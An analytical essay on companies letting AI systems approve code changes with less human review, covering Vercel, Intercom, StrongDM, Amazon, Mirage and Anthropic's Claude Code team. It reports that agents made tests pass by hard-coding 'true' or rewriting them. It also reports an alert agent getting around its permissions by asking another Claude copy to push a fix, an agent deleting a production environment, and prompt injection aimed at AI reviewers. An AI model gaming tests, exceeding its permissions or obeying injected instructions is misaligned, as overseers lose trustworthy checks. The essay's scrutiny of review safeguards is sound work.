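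Most of the safeguards are therefore meant to prevent wrong labels. The model must quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, so that it can't rely on the title. Vercel tuned it to err towards high risk, because an unnecessary review does less harm than shipping risky code that nobody has read. Even so, the model failed to label 8% of security changes as high risk. Two fixed rules catch some of these. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to certain folders always need approval from the people listed as responsible for them in a file called CODEOWNERS. If the model fails or returns nonsense, the change goes to a person.

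An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in a pull request. Vercel gives the model no tools, accepts only the two labels as answers, strips out invisible characters and never automatically approves a first-time contributor's work. It says the worst result of a successful attack would be one low-risk change that merges unreviewed. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would want the model to label a high-risk change as low-risk. The attacker would still have to use a trusted author's account or trick a trusted author's agent, and stay out of the protected folders.

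The company first ran the model silently and spent about three weeks improving the prompt. It then showed the labels to engineers, who could dispute them, before switching on automatic approval. It planned to stop if reverts or rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) tripled, or if the engineers turned against the scheme.

None of that happened. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers also raised security concerns in 27.2% of cases, up from 6.3%. They may have had more time to think, or the warning that Vercel's agent posts on high-risk changes may have prompted them.

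Even with the extra time, reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, almost the same share as before. The only rollback that involved an incident was of a change that the model had correctly labelled high risk and a person had then approved.

### Intercom's approving agents

Intercom's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling research and development productivity within a year, similar to the target at the company that He and colleagues studied. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents now drive more than 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and the AI reviewer approves over 19% of all pull requests without a human reviewer.

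Intercom's system looks for faults, which Vercel's classifier does not. Separate agents check whether the description states a clear problem, whether the diff does what the description promises, whether the logic is right and whether the change is safe. They also trace the effects of a change into other files. In a trial on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A reviewer that works this way would have some chance of finding the shop's invoice bug.

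The system does not approve large changes and prompts the author to split them, which makes each smaller change easier to undo. Any engineer can still request a human review. The author also has to watch the change go live, about 12 minutes after the merge, and be ready to roll it back.

Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. Approval was 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of changes were approved. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 pull requests written by Claude went through with approval from Intercom's AI system and no human review or approval.

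Intercom also published revert rates for code by AI and by people.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (programs on the company's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what customers see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

These figures compare pull requests by who wrote them, not who approved them, though the company presents them as evidence for its automated approvals. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and AI approves 19%, people still approve roughly four fifths of the agents' work. Much of the tenfold gap between agent and human authors may also come from the choice of tasks, since people may keep the awkward ones for themselves.

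More broadly, Intercom reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This is encouraging because downtime reflects harm to customers, but many things changed at Intercom during those months, and humans still gave most approvals. Intercom also says that most of its largest outages did not come from changes to product code.

### What a run without failures proves

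Intercom's pilot of 100 changes without a revert is weak evidence that AI approval doesn't raise the revert rate, because few reverts were expected anyway. If AI approval made no difference and Intercom reverted the pilot's changes at the 0.53% rate for AI-written backend code, the chance of seeing no reverts would be 0.9947^100, or 59%. If AI approval had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 34%.

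The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible. If each change fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* changes in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the limit where that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. With no failures in 100 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is above Vercel's 1.7% revert rate for changes of all kinds before its experiment.

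Larger trials put tighter limits on the incident rate. Customer.io, a marketing software company, reports 500 AI-approved pull requests without a production incident (Bates, *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*).

| Company | AI-approved changes | Failures | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom, pilot | just over 100 | 0 reverts | about 3% |
| Customer.io | 500 | 0 incidents | 0.6% |
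| Vercel | 671 | 0 reverts | 0.45% |

Vercel gives a limit of 0.6%, using a slightly more cautious formula. Both figures are low. At the current rate of about 230 unreviewed merges a week, 0.45% would mean about one revert a week, mostly of changes to styling and documentation.

But a low failure rate among unreviewed changes doesn't show that review was useless, because low-risk changes rarely fail anyway. If a company lets its safest changes skip review, those changes will fail less often than the rest even if reviewers were catching bugs. A fair comparison would be with human-reviewed changes of equal risk.

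Vercel came close to making one. Human review of low-risk changes had become optional, and engineers still had 513 of 1,184 reviewed. The company reverted two of those 513 and none of the 671 that skipped review. (In these figures only 57% of low-risk changes skipped review, so the headline 58% of all pull requests must come from a later period or a different count.)

Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, which weakens the comparison. They probably asked for review when they were unsure, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier than unreviewed ones with the same label. If so, the reviewed group could have had more reverts even if review prevented several failures.

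Two reverts are also too few to compare the groups with any precision. If review made no difference, both would land in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. If skipping review made a revert 2.7 times as likely, both would still land there about 5% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would need around 6,000 changes in each group, assigned at random.

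Counting what reviewers find would give an answer sooner. Reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of Vercel's low-risk pull requests. If the 671 unreviewed ones were similar, a reviewer would have requested changes on about six of them, even though Vercel reverted none. Some of those requests would have concerned taste, but others may have concerned real faults that were too small to justify a revert or that someone fixed in a later change.

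Other faults surface too late for a revert count to include them. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that stayed in the live system for over three months before it contributed to a worldwide outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A revert count taken a month after the release would have counted the fix as a success. Vercel's 1,184 low-risk changes amount to only about a month of work at its usual pace.

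Woodruff also notes that conventional review failed to stop that week's outages. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, similarly points out that existing safeguards neither detected nor contained the fault. Intercom makes the same argument about its own history, since people had approved every product change that caused an outage. This shows that human approval doesn't guarantee a change is safe. But people had approved nearly all changes, so they were bound to have approved the bad ones, and nobody knows how many outages their reviews prevented.

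The published results support dropping mandatory human review for changes such as styling and documentation, where failures are rare and easy to undo. They do not yet support dropping it for changes to payments or logins. Neither Vercel nor Intercom has shown what would happen if those changes skipped human review, and Vercel requires it for them.

### StrongDM's ban on human review

StrongDM goes much further, even though it sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and databases, where mistakes are dangerous. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, sets out two rules for its AI team: people must not write code, and they must not review it. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room to improve. That comes to $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days, so the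 approach saves time but may not save money.

The three people who founded the team in July 2025 soon discovered that ordinary tests could not replace a person reading the code. To make a test pass, an agent would sometimes write a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team therefore began checking the code against "scenarios", each describing something a user would do from start to finish. It often stores these outside the codebase, out of the agent's reach.

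Other models then judge how the finished software behaves in each scenario. The team replaces the usual pass or fail with "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team can also use these imitations to try failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

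This is a serious substitute for part of what reviewers do. A scenario that covered invoices would have caught the shop's bug, but someone has to think of including invoices. Models also build the imitations and judge the results, so a misunderstanding they share with the coding agent could survive every run. An average is also an awkward measure for security software, because even if 99% of runs would satisfy the user, an attacker will look for the other 1%.

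McCarthy published no defect or revert rates, so nobody outside the company can compare the results with Vercel's or Intercom's. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach inverts the way society assigns responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If a change at StrongDM let an intruder in, investigators could question only the people who wrote the scenarios, because there would be no human author or reviewer to ask what they had checked.

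### Debian and OWASP: someone must answer for the code

Newman and colleagues contrast StrongDM with Debian and OWASP, which they say require human review of every pull request. The Debian and OWASP documents differ from each other more than that suggests.

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals, ranging from a total ban on AI contributions to fairly open acceptance. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat its closest rival by 203 votes to 148. The winning text, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before submitting it, and calls uploading such work blindly inconsistent with Debian's practices. Contributors remain responsible for the result, whatever tool they use. Automated changes that affect many packages need prior discussion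 and a person overseeing the process.

Debian's resolution doesn't require a second person to approve anything. A developer complies by carefully reading and testing an agent's work. This addresses a gap in Vercel's published rules, which determine whether a second person must look at a change but don't require the author to read it. Debian's rule is close to the remedy Microsoft's developers liked best, which was for authors to review their own changes first.

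Debian has little means of enforcing this. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that because contributors don't have to disclose AI use, a maintainer can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. The closest rival proposal would have asked contributors to disclose substantial AI use. Some of the losing proposals also gave more weight to the burden on reviewers. According to the proposed ban, newcomers who submit AI output strain the volunteers who check it and can burn them out. Another proposal included the objection that the extra work often falls on someone other than the person using the AI.

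OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is stricter. It recommends that every AI-generated change have a human owner, and that a developer explicitly approve the change before the merge to indicate that they have reviewed and understood it. It also advises against deploying AI-generated code that no human has reviewed, even if an AI has approved it. Vercel's and Intercom's policies conflict with this advice, and StrongDM rejects it outright. But OWASP's guidance is not binding, and its section on accountability does not say that the approver must be someone other than the person who ran the agent.

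OWASP gives responsibility as one reason, because an AI tool can't accept any. Its other reasons concern security:

- Agents often edit files that have nothing to do with the task. A reviewer who expects a price change may not notice that the agent also altered the build settings.
- Agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting them or weakening what they check.
- Build and installation scripts run automatically, often with wide access, so one bad line there can do more damage than a bug in the product.
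- An attacker can put instructions in a pull request that take control of an AI reviewer, which may hold passwords to other systems.

People share all of these weaknesses except the last. A person can also miss an unrelated edit, which OWASP calls the most common way reviews fail in agentic coding. It recommends reading every file individually and having CI flag unexpected edits. Human approval gives little protection if the approver reads only the summary, as many of Vercel's reviewers may have done when they approved changes in under five minutes.

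Similarly, holding someone accountable for a change does not by itself require a second human reader. Intercom also holds the engineer who ships a change accountable, even when AI approved it. But the accountable person must have had the time and knowledge to judge the change, and the Microsoft survey suggests this is becoming less common.

### Sign-off after outages at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour one that kept customers from checking out. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw an internal briefing that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that line. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important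 parts of the site. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes this account. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

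Some of the disagreement may be about wording. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If that rule covered every change to those systems, Amazon could have tightened approval without adopting a rule about AI. The reported senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial, and it isn't clear from the public evidence who is right.

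If Amazon's version is correct, a person wrote or carried out the change, so a rule for AI-written code would not have covered the incident, but a rule based on how important the system is would have. Vercel's labels similarly depend on what a change touches, not who wrote it.

Amazon says it added a human check after an earlier outage. In December 2025, AWS, its cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report described by GeekWire. AWS denied that AI was the cause and said that only a tool for tracking cloud costs had gone down. It also said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", The Stack reports, but did not explain who counts as a peer. This check controls who may alter a running system, which pull request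 review cannot do if an agent can act on that system directly.

Outages pushed one firm in the Harvard study towards stricter approval, and they may be doing the same at other companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. That figure is a weak measure of how risky such code is, because a company that merges thousands of changes a year is counted even if only one of them causes an outage, and most companies had outages before AI wrote any code.

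### How a bot's approval can satisfy an audit rule

Auditors want evidence of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to carry out a risky action alone. For example, the employee who enters a payment should not also approve it. In software, this usually means that someone other than the author approves each change.

Many software companies undergo a SOC 2 audit to reassure customers. Its rule on changes, quoted in *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* by the software company Mirage, requires a company to authorise, test and approve them, among other steps, but doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each one. Vercel argues that auditors need a consistent, documented process, and that a written risk assessment is better evidence than a click on "approve". Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding its scheme, and Mirage worked out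 its policy with its auditors at Richey May. These are the companies' own accounts, and another auditor might be stricter.

A team can also lose separation of duties by accident. According to Anthropic, GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a project requires before a merge. Suppose the shop requires one approval. A programmer asks an agent to change the price function, a review bot approves the result, and GitHub allows the merge. The approval rule is still on, but it no longer guarantees that a second person is involved. Here the programmer is the only one, and may not have read the code.

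Anthropic lists the settings that prevent this. Each closes a different gap.

| Setting | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Require approval from a code owner | A bot's approval is enough to reach the required number |
| Give every folder an owner, and make every owner a person | A change to a folder with no owner needs no particular person's approval |
| Cancel approvals when someone pushes new code | An agent adds code after the person has approved |
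| Turn off bypass | Someone with special permissions merges without approval |
| Keep owners' login details away from agents | An agent approves a change in a person's name |

Mirage deliberately uses the same GitHub feature. Its AI reviewer, which runs on Claude Opus, recommends approval or changes, and a bot turns the recommendation into a formal GitHub review so that it counts for the audit. Anything short of a clear approval becomes a request for changes. Mirage identifies high-risk changes by file path instead of using a model. Changes to login code, database changes, build scripts and outside libraries are among those that need a human reviewer other than the author.

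The list also includes the files that define what counts as high risk. Otherwise, an author could edit the rules and then have the bot approve whatever the new rules allowed, so one person would again control both duties. OWASP recommends similar care with the instruction files that steer AI tools.

Every Friday, Mirage collects the changes that only AI approved, and people review them all. Authors don't have to wait for a human reviewer, but people still have to read the code. A fault can also be live for up to a week before a person looks at it. At the shop, invoices could be a hundred times too high for that whole week unless a customer complained first.

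## How the Claude Code team moved most reading to machines

At Mirage, people read every change within about a week of the merge, but the team at Anthropic that builds Claude Code no longer tries to read everything. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and other copies of Claude do most of the reviewing. Wang reported on 15 October 2026 that the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

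The total number of reverts probably rose, but by much less than the amount of code merged. If pull requests exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

Before Claude Code became available in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The Claude Code team has gone further. Its director of engineering had not seen a commit made without Claude's help in four months (Fung, in *Running an AI-native engineering org*).

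Engineers don't start many of these changes themselves. Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat program Slack, can watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request to fix each one. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag was landing 65% of the team's product pull requests in July.

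Claude Code has its own repository, separate from Anthropic's much larger main codebase. In the main codebase, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure looks like a peak. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes Anthropic's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. Using the early September figure, the increase since May was about sevenfold instead of twelvefold. Anthropic also replaced pull requests in that codebase with its own kind of change request over the summer, so a September change may not be the same size as a May one.

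Either way, people could not read it all. If reviewers spent about 40 minutes on each change, as Google's developers did, 17,000 changes a day would require about 1,400 full-time reviewers.

Coding is no longer the constraint on building systems at Anthropic. The company says the bottleneck is now source control, builds and CI, which engineers designed for the pace of human work. CI alone checks out the code about 25 million times a day, and a team of seven spent five months replacing Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code. Anthropic reached this bottleneck after automating much of its code review, the step where Chen and Stratton's firms got stuck.

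### At most one person

Wang says code review has two purposes: finding problems before they ship and building a shared understanding of the code. Wang focuses mainly on the first, and considers "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it.

The team therefore wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. If Claude Tag wrote the change in response to a bug report, the one person might be an engineer who was working on something else when the pull request arrived.

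To see whether it is saving human time, the team tracks the number of human approvals and human comments per pull request, and how long each pull request waits for a person. For approvals, it looks at the 95th percentile as well as the median, because the median can hide a few changes that need many approvals. The team checks these measures against the rates of reverts and incidents. If either rate rises, it concludes that it has only moved human time from reviewing to repairing.

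Those limits matter because a goal measured only in staff hours would permit a lot of damage. If a review takes 40 minutes and a bad change takes ten hours to repair, skipping review saves time as long as it lets through fewer than one extra bad change for every 15 changes. Customers would not tolerate that many. The team's much stricter rule allows no increase at all. But it applies to rates, so if the team counts incidents per pull request, it could double its output and stay within the limit while customers noticed twice as many incidents.

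### Checks before the merge

Most of the review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a tool that flags style problems and simple errors), and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. According to Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, an engineer who has to verify everything by hand can supervise only one or two agents, but these checks can raise that number to dozens or hundreds.

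Osmani recommends three kinds of test in particular:

- End-to-end tests go through a whole task as a user would, such as filling a cart and paying. They are hard to fool, because a feature either works or doesn't.
- Property tests start from a rule that must always hold, such as "an account balance can never become negative". A program then generates thousands of inputs to try to break it.
- Differential tests run the old and new versions on the same inputs and report every difference.

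A differential test on the online shop's invoices would have caught the price bug immediately, since every total would have risen a hundredfold. It can't help with a new feature, which has no old version to compare against. Tests also have to be reliable. If one fails at random, agents start rerunning it instead of fixing the code.

Once the pull request is open, CI checks the code on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and the system ranks the confirmed findings by severity. A separate security review follows its own instructions. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge, whereas the Code Review product that Anthropic sells is only advisory by default.

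Because an AI reviewer doesn't get tired, it can keep reviewing for too long. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, paddo notes, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The reviewer was also spending most of its effort on code the change had not introduced, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The engineers who replaced Git had a similar problem. They found adversarial review very effective, but had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to meet hypothetical objections.

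The team tests the reviewer as well as the code. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set. It keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score on that set improves. Wu says a new model has to go through the whole set before it replaces the old one. Most companies could copy this with little effort, since they already have a record of their own outages. But such a set contains only the failures that somebody noticed, and a reviewer can get better at catching those without getting better at catching others.

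All of these reviewers are Claude, so a bug that gets past one may get past them all. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, argues in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that agents with narrow, separate jobs do not share blind spots. That is probably too optimistic, since different instructions did little to keep failures from overlapping in Nogueira and colleagues' experiments.

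### When a person must approve

A classifier then reads the change and decides whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals. Vercel's classifier makes a similar choice, but its label can be the only check on a change. At Anthropic, a change in the lowest tier has already been through tests and two AI reviews.

A person must always review changes to some files, regardless of the classifier's output. Paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that control CI. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so the team has closed the gap that lets a bot satisfy GitHub's approval rule. An owner must also approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model.

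The risk of a change depends on what an error would break as well as how likely the error is. The team corrects a faulty feature by sending users a new version through the auto-updater, so if a change breaks the updater itself, the correction may never reach them. An error in the CI files could switch off the checks that every later change depends on.

Elsewhere at Anthropic, whole codebases require human approval, and Clinton reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Fung wants specialists to look at security-sensitive code and at trust boundaries, the points where a system accepts data or commands from something it trusts less. Fung also wants people to review for more than bugs, with lawyers judging legal risk, and designers and product managers judging taste.

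The Claude Code team took more than six months to reach this arrangement. At first, people reviewed everything. According to Wu, the team then identified files for which the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues, and stopped requiring human review for those. The 100% presumably covers only issues that people had raised or that had later caused trouble, so a bug that neither the AI nor the people noticed would not lower the figure.

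Clinton describes further precautions across the company. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments, and security staff try to get malicious changes past it. People also check a sample of the automated approvals later, weighted toward the risky ones. Sampling shows roughly how often the system is wrong, but it catches few individual mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 automated approvals are bad and people read a random 5%, they will find about one of the 20. The other 19 stay in the product until they are found some other way. Weighting the sample by risk improves those odds only if the classifier has judged the risk correctly.

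Human approval has stopped at least one unexpected change. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts but has no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, without being told to, this agent messaged another copy of Claude on Slack, one that could write code, and asked it to push a fix. A person caught the fix in review. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to cover the other agents it can reach. The case also shows the risk of automating final approval for changes of this kind. The code itself might have been perfectly good, and a search for bugs in the diff would not reveal that the agent had found a way around its permissions.

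### Rollback in place of reading

An approved change joins a merge queue, where the system applies it to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again. This catches changes that work separately but break the code when combined. At the shop, one programmer might rename the price function while another adds a new call to it under the old name. Each pull request would pass its tests on its own, but the shop's code would break once both had merged.

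The team then ships new features behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without releasing new code. Anthropic's employees get the feature first, followed by users on the "latest" release channel and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, revert the change or repair the fault with another change ("fix forward").

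Early release to staff works well for finding fairly common faults. Suppose a fault appears in one session in 10,000 and employees run 5,000 sessions a day. The chance that at least one employee encounters it is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39%, on the first day, and 97% within a week. But if the fault depends on something no employee has, such as a customer's unusual network, the chance is zero however long the team waits. The employee also has to recognise and report the fault.

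Wang's account treats fast recovery as the last layer, which handles whatever the others let through. This is a reasonable trade for many changes, because reading everything costs time on every change, while recovery costs time only on the bad ones. How far it can replace prior review depends on how the harm builds up:

*H* = *r*(*n* + *u*) + *L*

Here *H* is the total harm, *r* is the harm per hour, *n* is the time until someone notices, *u* is the time to undo the change, and *L* is harm that undoing the change can't reverse.

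Rollback tools reduce only *u*. If the shop sends 30 invoices an hour and the first customer complains after four hours, a rollback that takes an hour leaves 150 wrong invoices. A five-minute rollback leaves about 122. Adding monitoring that raised an alarm after ten minutes would cut the number to about eight.

Nothing in this process reduces *L* after the fact. The shop can correct its invoices and apologise, but if the change had exposed customers' addresses, restoring the old code would close the leak without recovering the data. Similarly, the TrueNAS bug that Anthropic publicised at the launch of Code Review erased encryption keys, which reverting the code would not have restored. Claude Code can also edit and delete files on users' own computers, and a rollback at Anthropic could not repair the damage from a version that deleted the wrong ones.

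The number of approvers a classifier requires should therefore depend on whether the harm can be undone as well as how likely a fault is. The list of protected files suggests that the team thinks this way about billing and the updater. A team that copied the low approval numbers without the flags, the early release to staff and the monitoring would reduce human review without replacing it with other safeguards.

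### Why the team reverted a smaller share

The fall in reverts is encouraging, but it has several possible causes, and better review is only one of them.

Claude itself improved during the period the figures cover, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Willison guesses that Fable-class models are a key reason for the growth in merged changes. Better models probably also write fewer bugs. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the following spring, and the company expected it to become better within the year. The same models also reviewed the code, so the effects of better code and of machine review came at the same time.

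The changes may also have become smaller. If a team that merges 100 pull requests a month and reverts four split each one in two without changing the code, it would merge 200 and still revert about four, since each bug would usually be in only one half. The reverted share would fall from 4% to 2%, although the code would be no safer. This effect alone could produce figures like the Claude Code team's. Claude Tag could have had a similar effect by adding many small, easy bug fixes to the total.

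Finally, the recovery tools can lower the number of reverts. When an engineer turns off a flag or asks Claude for a quick repair, the faulty change stays in the codebase and doesn't count as reverted. Agents have made repairs easier, so teams may now repair changes they would once have reverted.

The team could separate some of these causes with data it probably has. Counting reverts per thousand changed lines would remove most of the effect of smaller pull requests. Adding up reverts, disabled flags and urgent repairs would show whether the faults had disappeared or just changed category. The team could isolate the effect of review by running the same old changes through the June and September reviewers, or by checking how many of the security team's planted changes each one caught.

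There is some direct evidence that AI review finds bugs that matter. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is valuable. Newer models would probably catch more.

That analysis supports adding AI review but provides little evidence about whether to remove human reviewers because, like Intercom's record of outages, it leaves out the bugs that human reviewers stopped. Two thirds of the incident bugs would have shipped even with AI review, which is a good reason to have the later layers.

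### What a revert count leaves out

A fault that builds slowly, such as a program using a little more memory with each release, may have no single change to revert. A revert count also misses faults that surface late, like the one in Microsoft's July fix. Wang's account appeared only two weeks after the end of September, which left little time for such faults to surface.

Security holes are worse because they cause no trouble until someone finds them, and that person may be an attacker. After the merge, Clinton's team looks for holes with simulated attacks, bug bounties, and continuous AI scans, which the company is introducing on a test copy of its systems. It also tests rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". The results of these checks would show more about how safe the code is than the revert rate does.

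Reverts also don't show whether anyone still understands the system. InfoQ highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That isn't alarming in itself, because it was true of large programs long before AI. It matters more whether at least one person understands each part well enough to take over when Claude is wrong. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that teams used to keep a common understanding partly through friction. Someone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions, which was slow but showed them both whether they still agreed on how it worked.

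Fung's team has removed much of that friction on purpose. Its members now ask Claude most questions about the code before asking a colleague. For complex pull requests, people sometimes produce a separate explanation for reviewers. These practices may work well for finding facts quickly, but they are less likely to reveal that two engineers have different ideas of what the system should do, since each gets an answer without talking to the other. The missing conversation would show up as time saved in the team's measures of human time.

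### A process that is also a product

Anthropic has a commercial reason to present this process favourably. On 23 November, less than six weeks after Wang's account, it began selling Claude Ship, a product that includes several of the same steps. The next day, Osmani, who co-wrote that account, published *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), which explains how readers can set up the process themselves. The "/ship" command opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings that Claude judges to be valid and watches for new problems for up to seven days. It does not commit changes to instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md, so the pull request's author has to do that by hand.

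The account includes details that marketing material would leave out, such as the 50 rounds of review. Even paddo, who criticises the lack of a second model, calls the process good. But all the figures on results come from Anthropic, which chose the months to compare.

Other companies may also find the process harder to afford. Anthropic charges $15 to $25 for an average review, so checking 17,000 changes a day once each would cost $255,000 to $425,000. Anthropic runs its own models and presumably pays much less. Clinton accepts that the company's bill will grow with the volume of code but expects the cost of each check to fall. A customer with 200 pull requests a month can easily pay for the AI reviews, but the rest of the process took one of the world's best-equipped software teams many months to build. It includes the tests, the flags, the staged releases and a record of past incidents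 to test the reviewer on.
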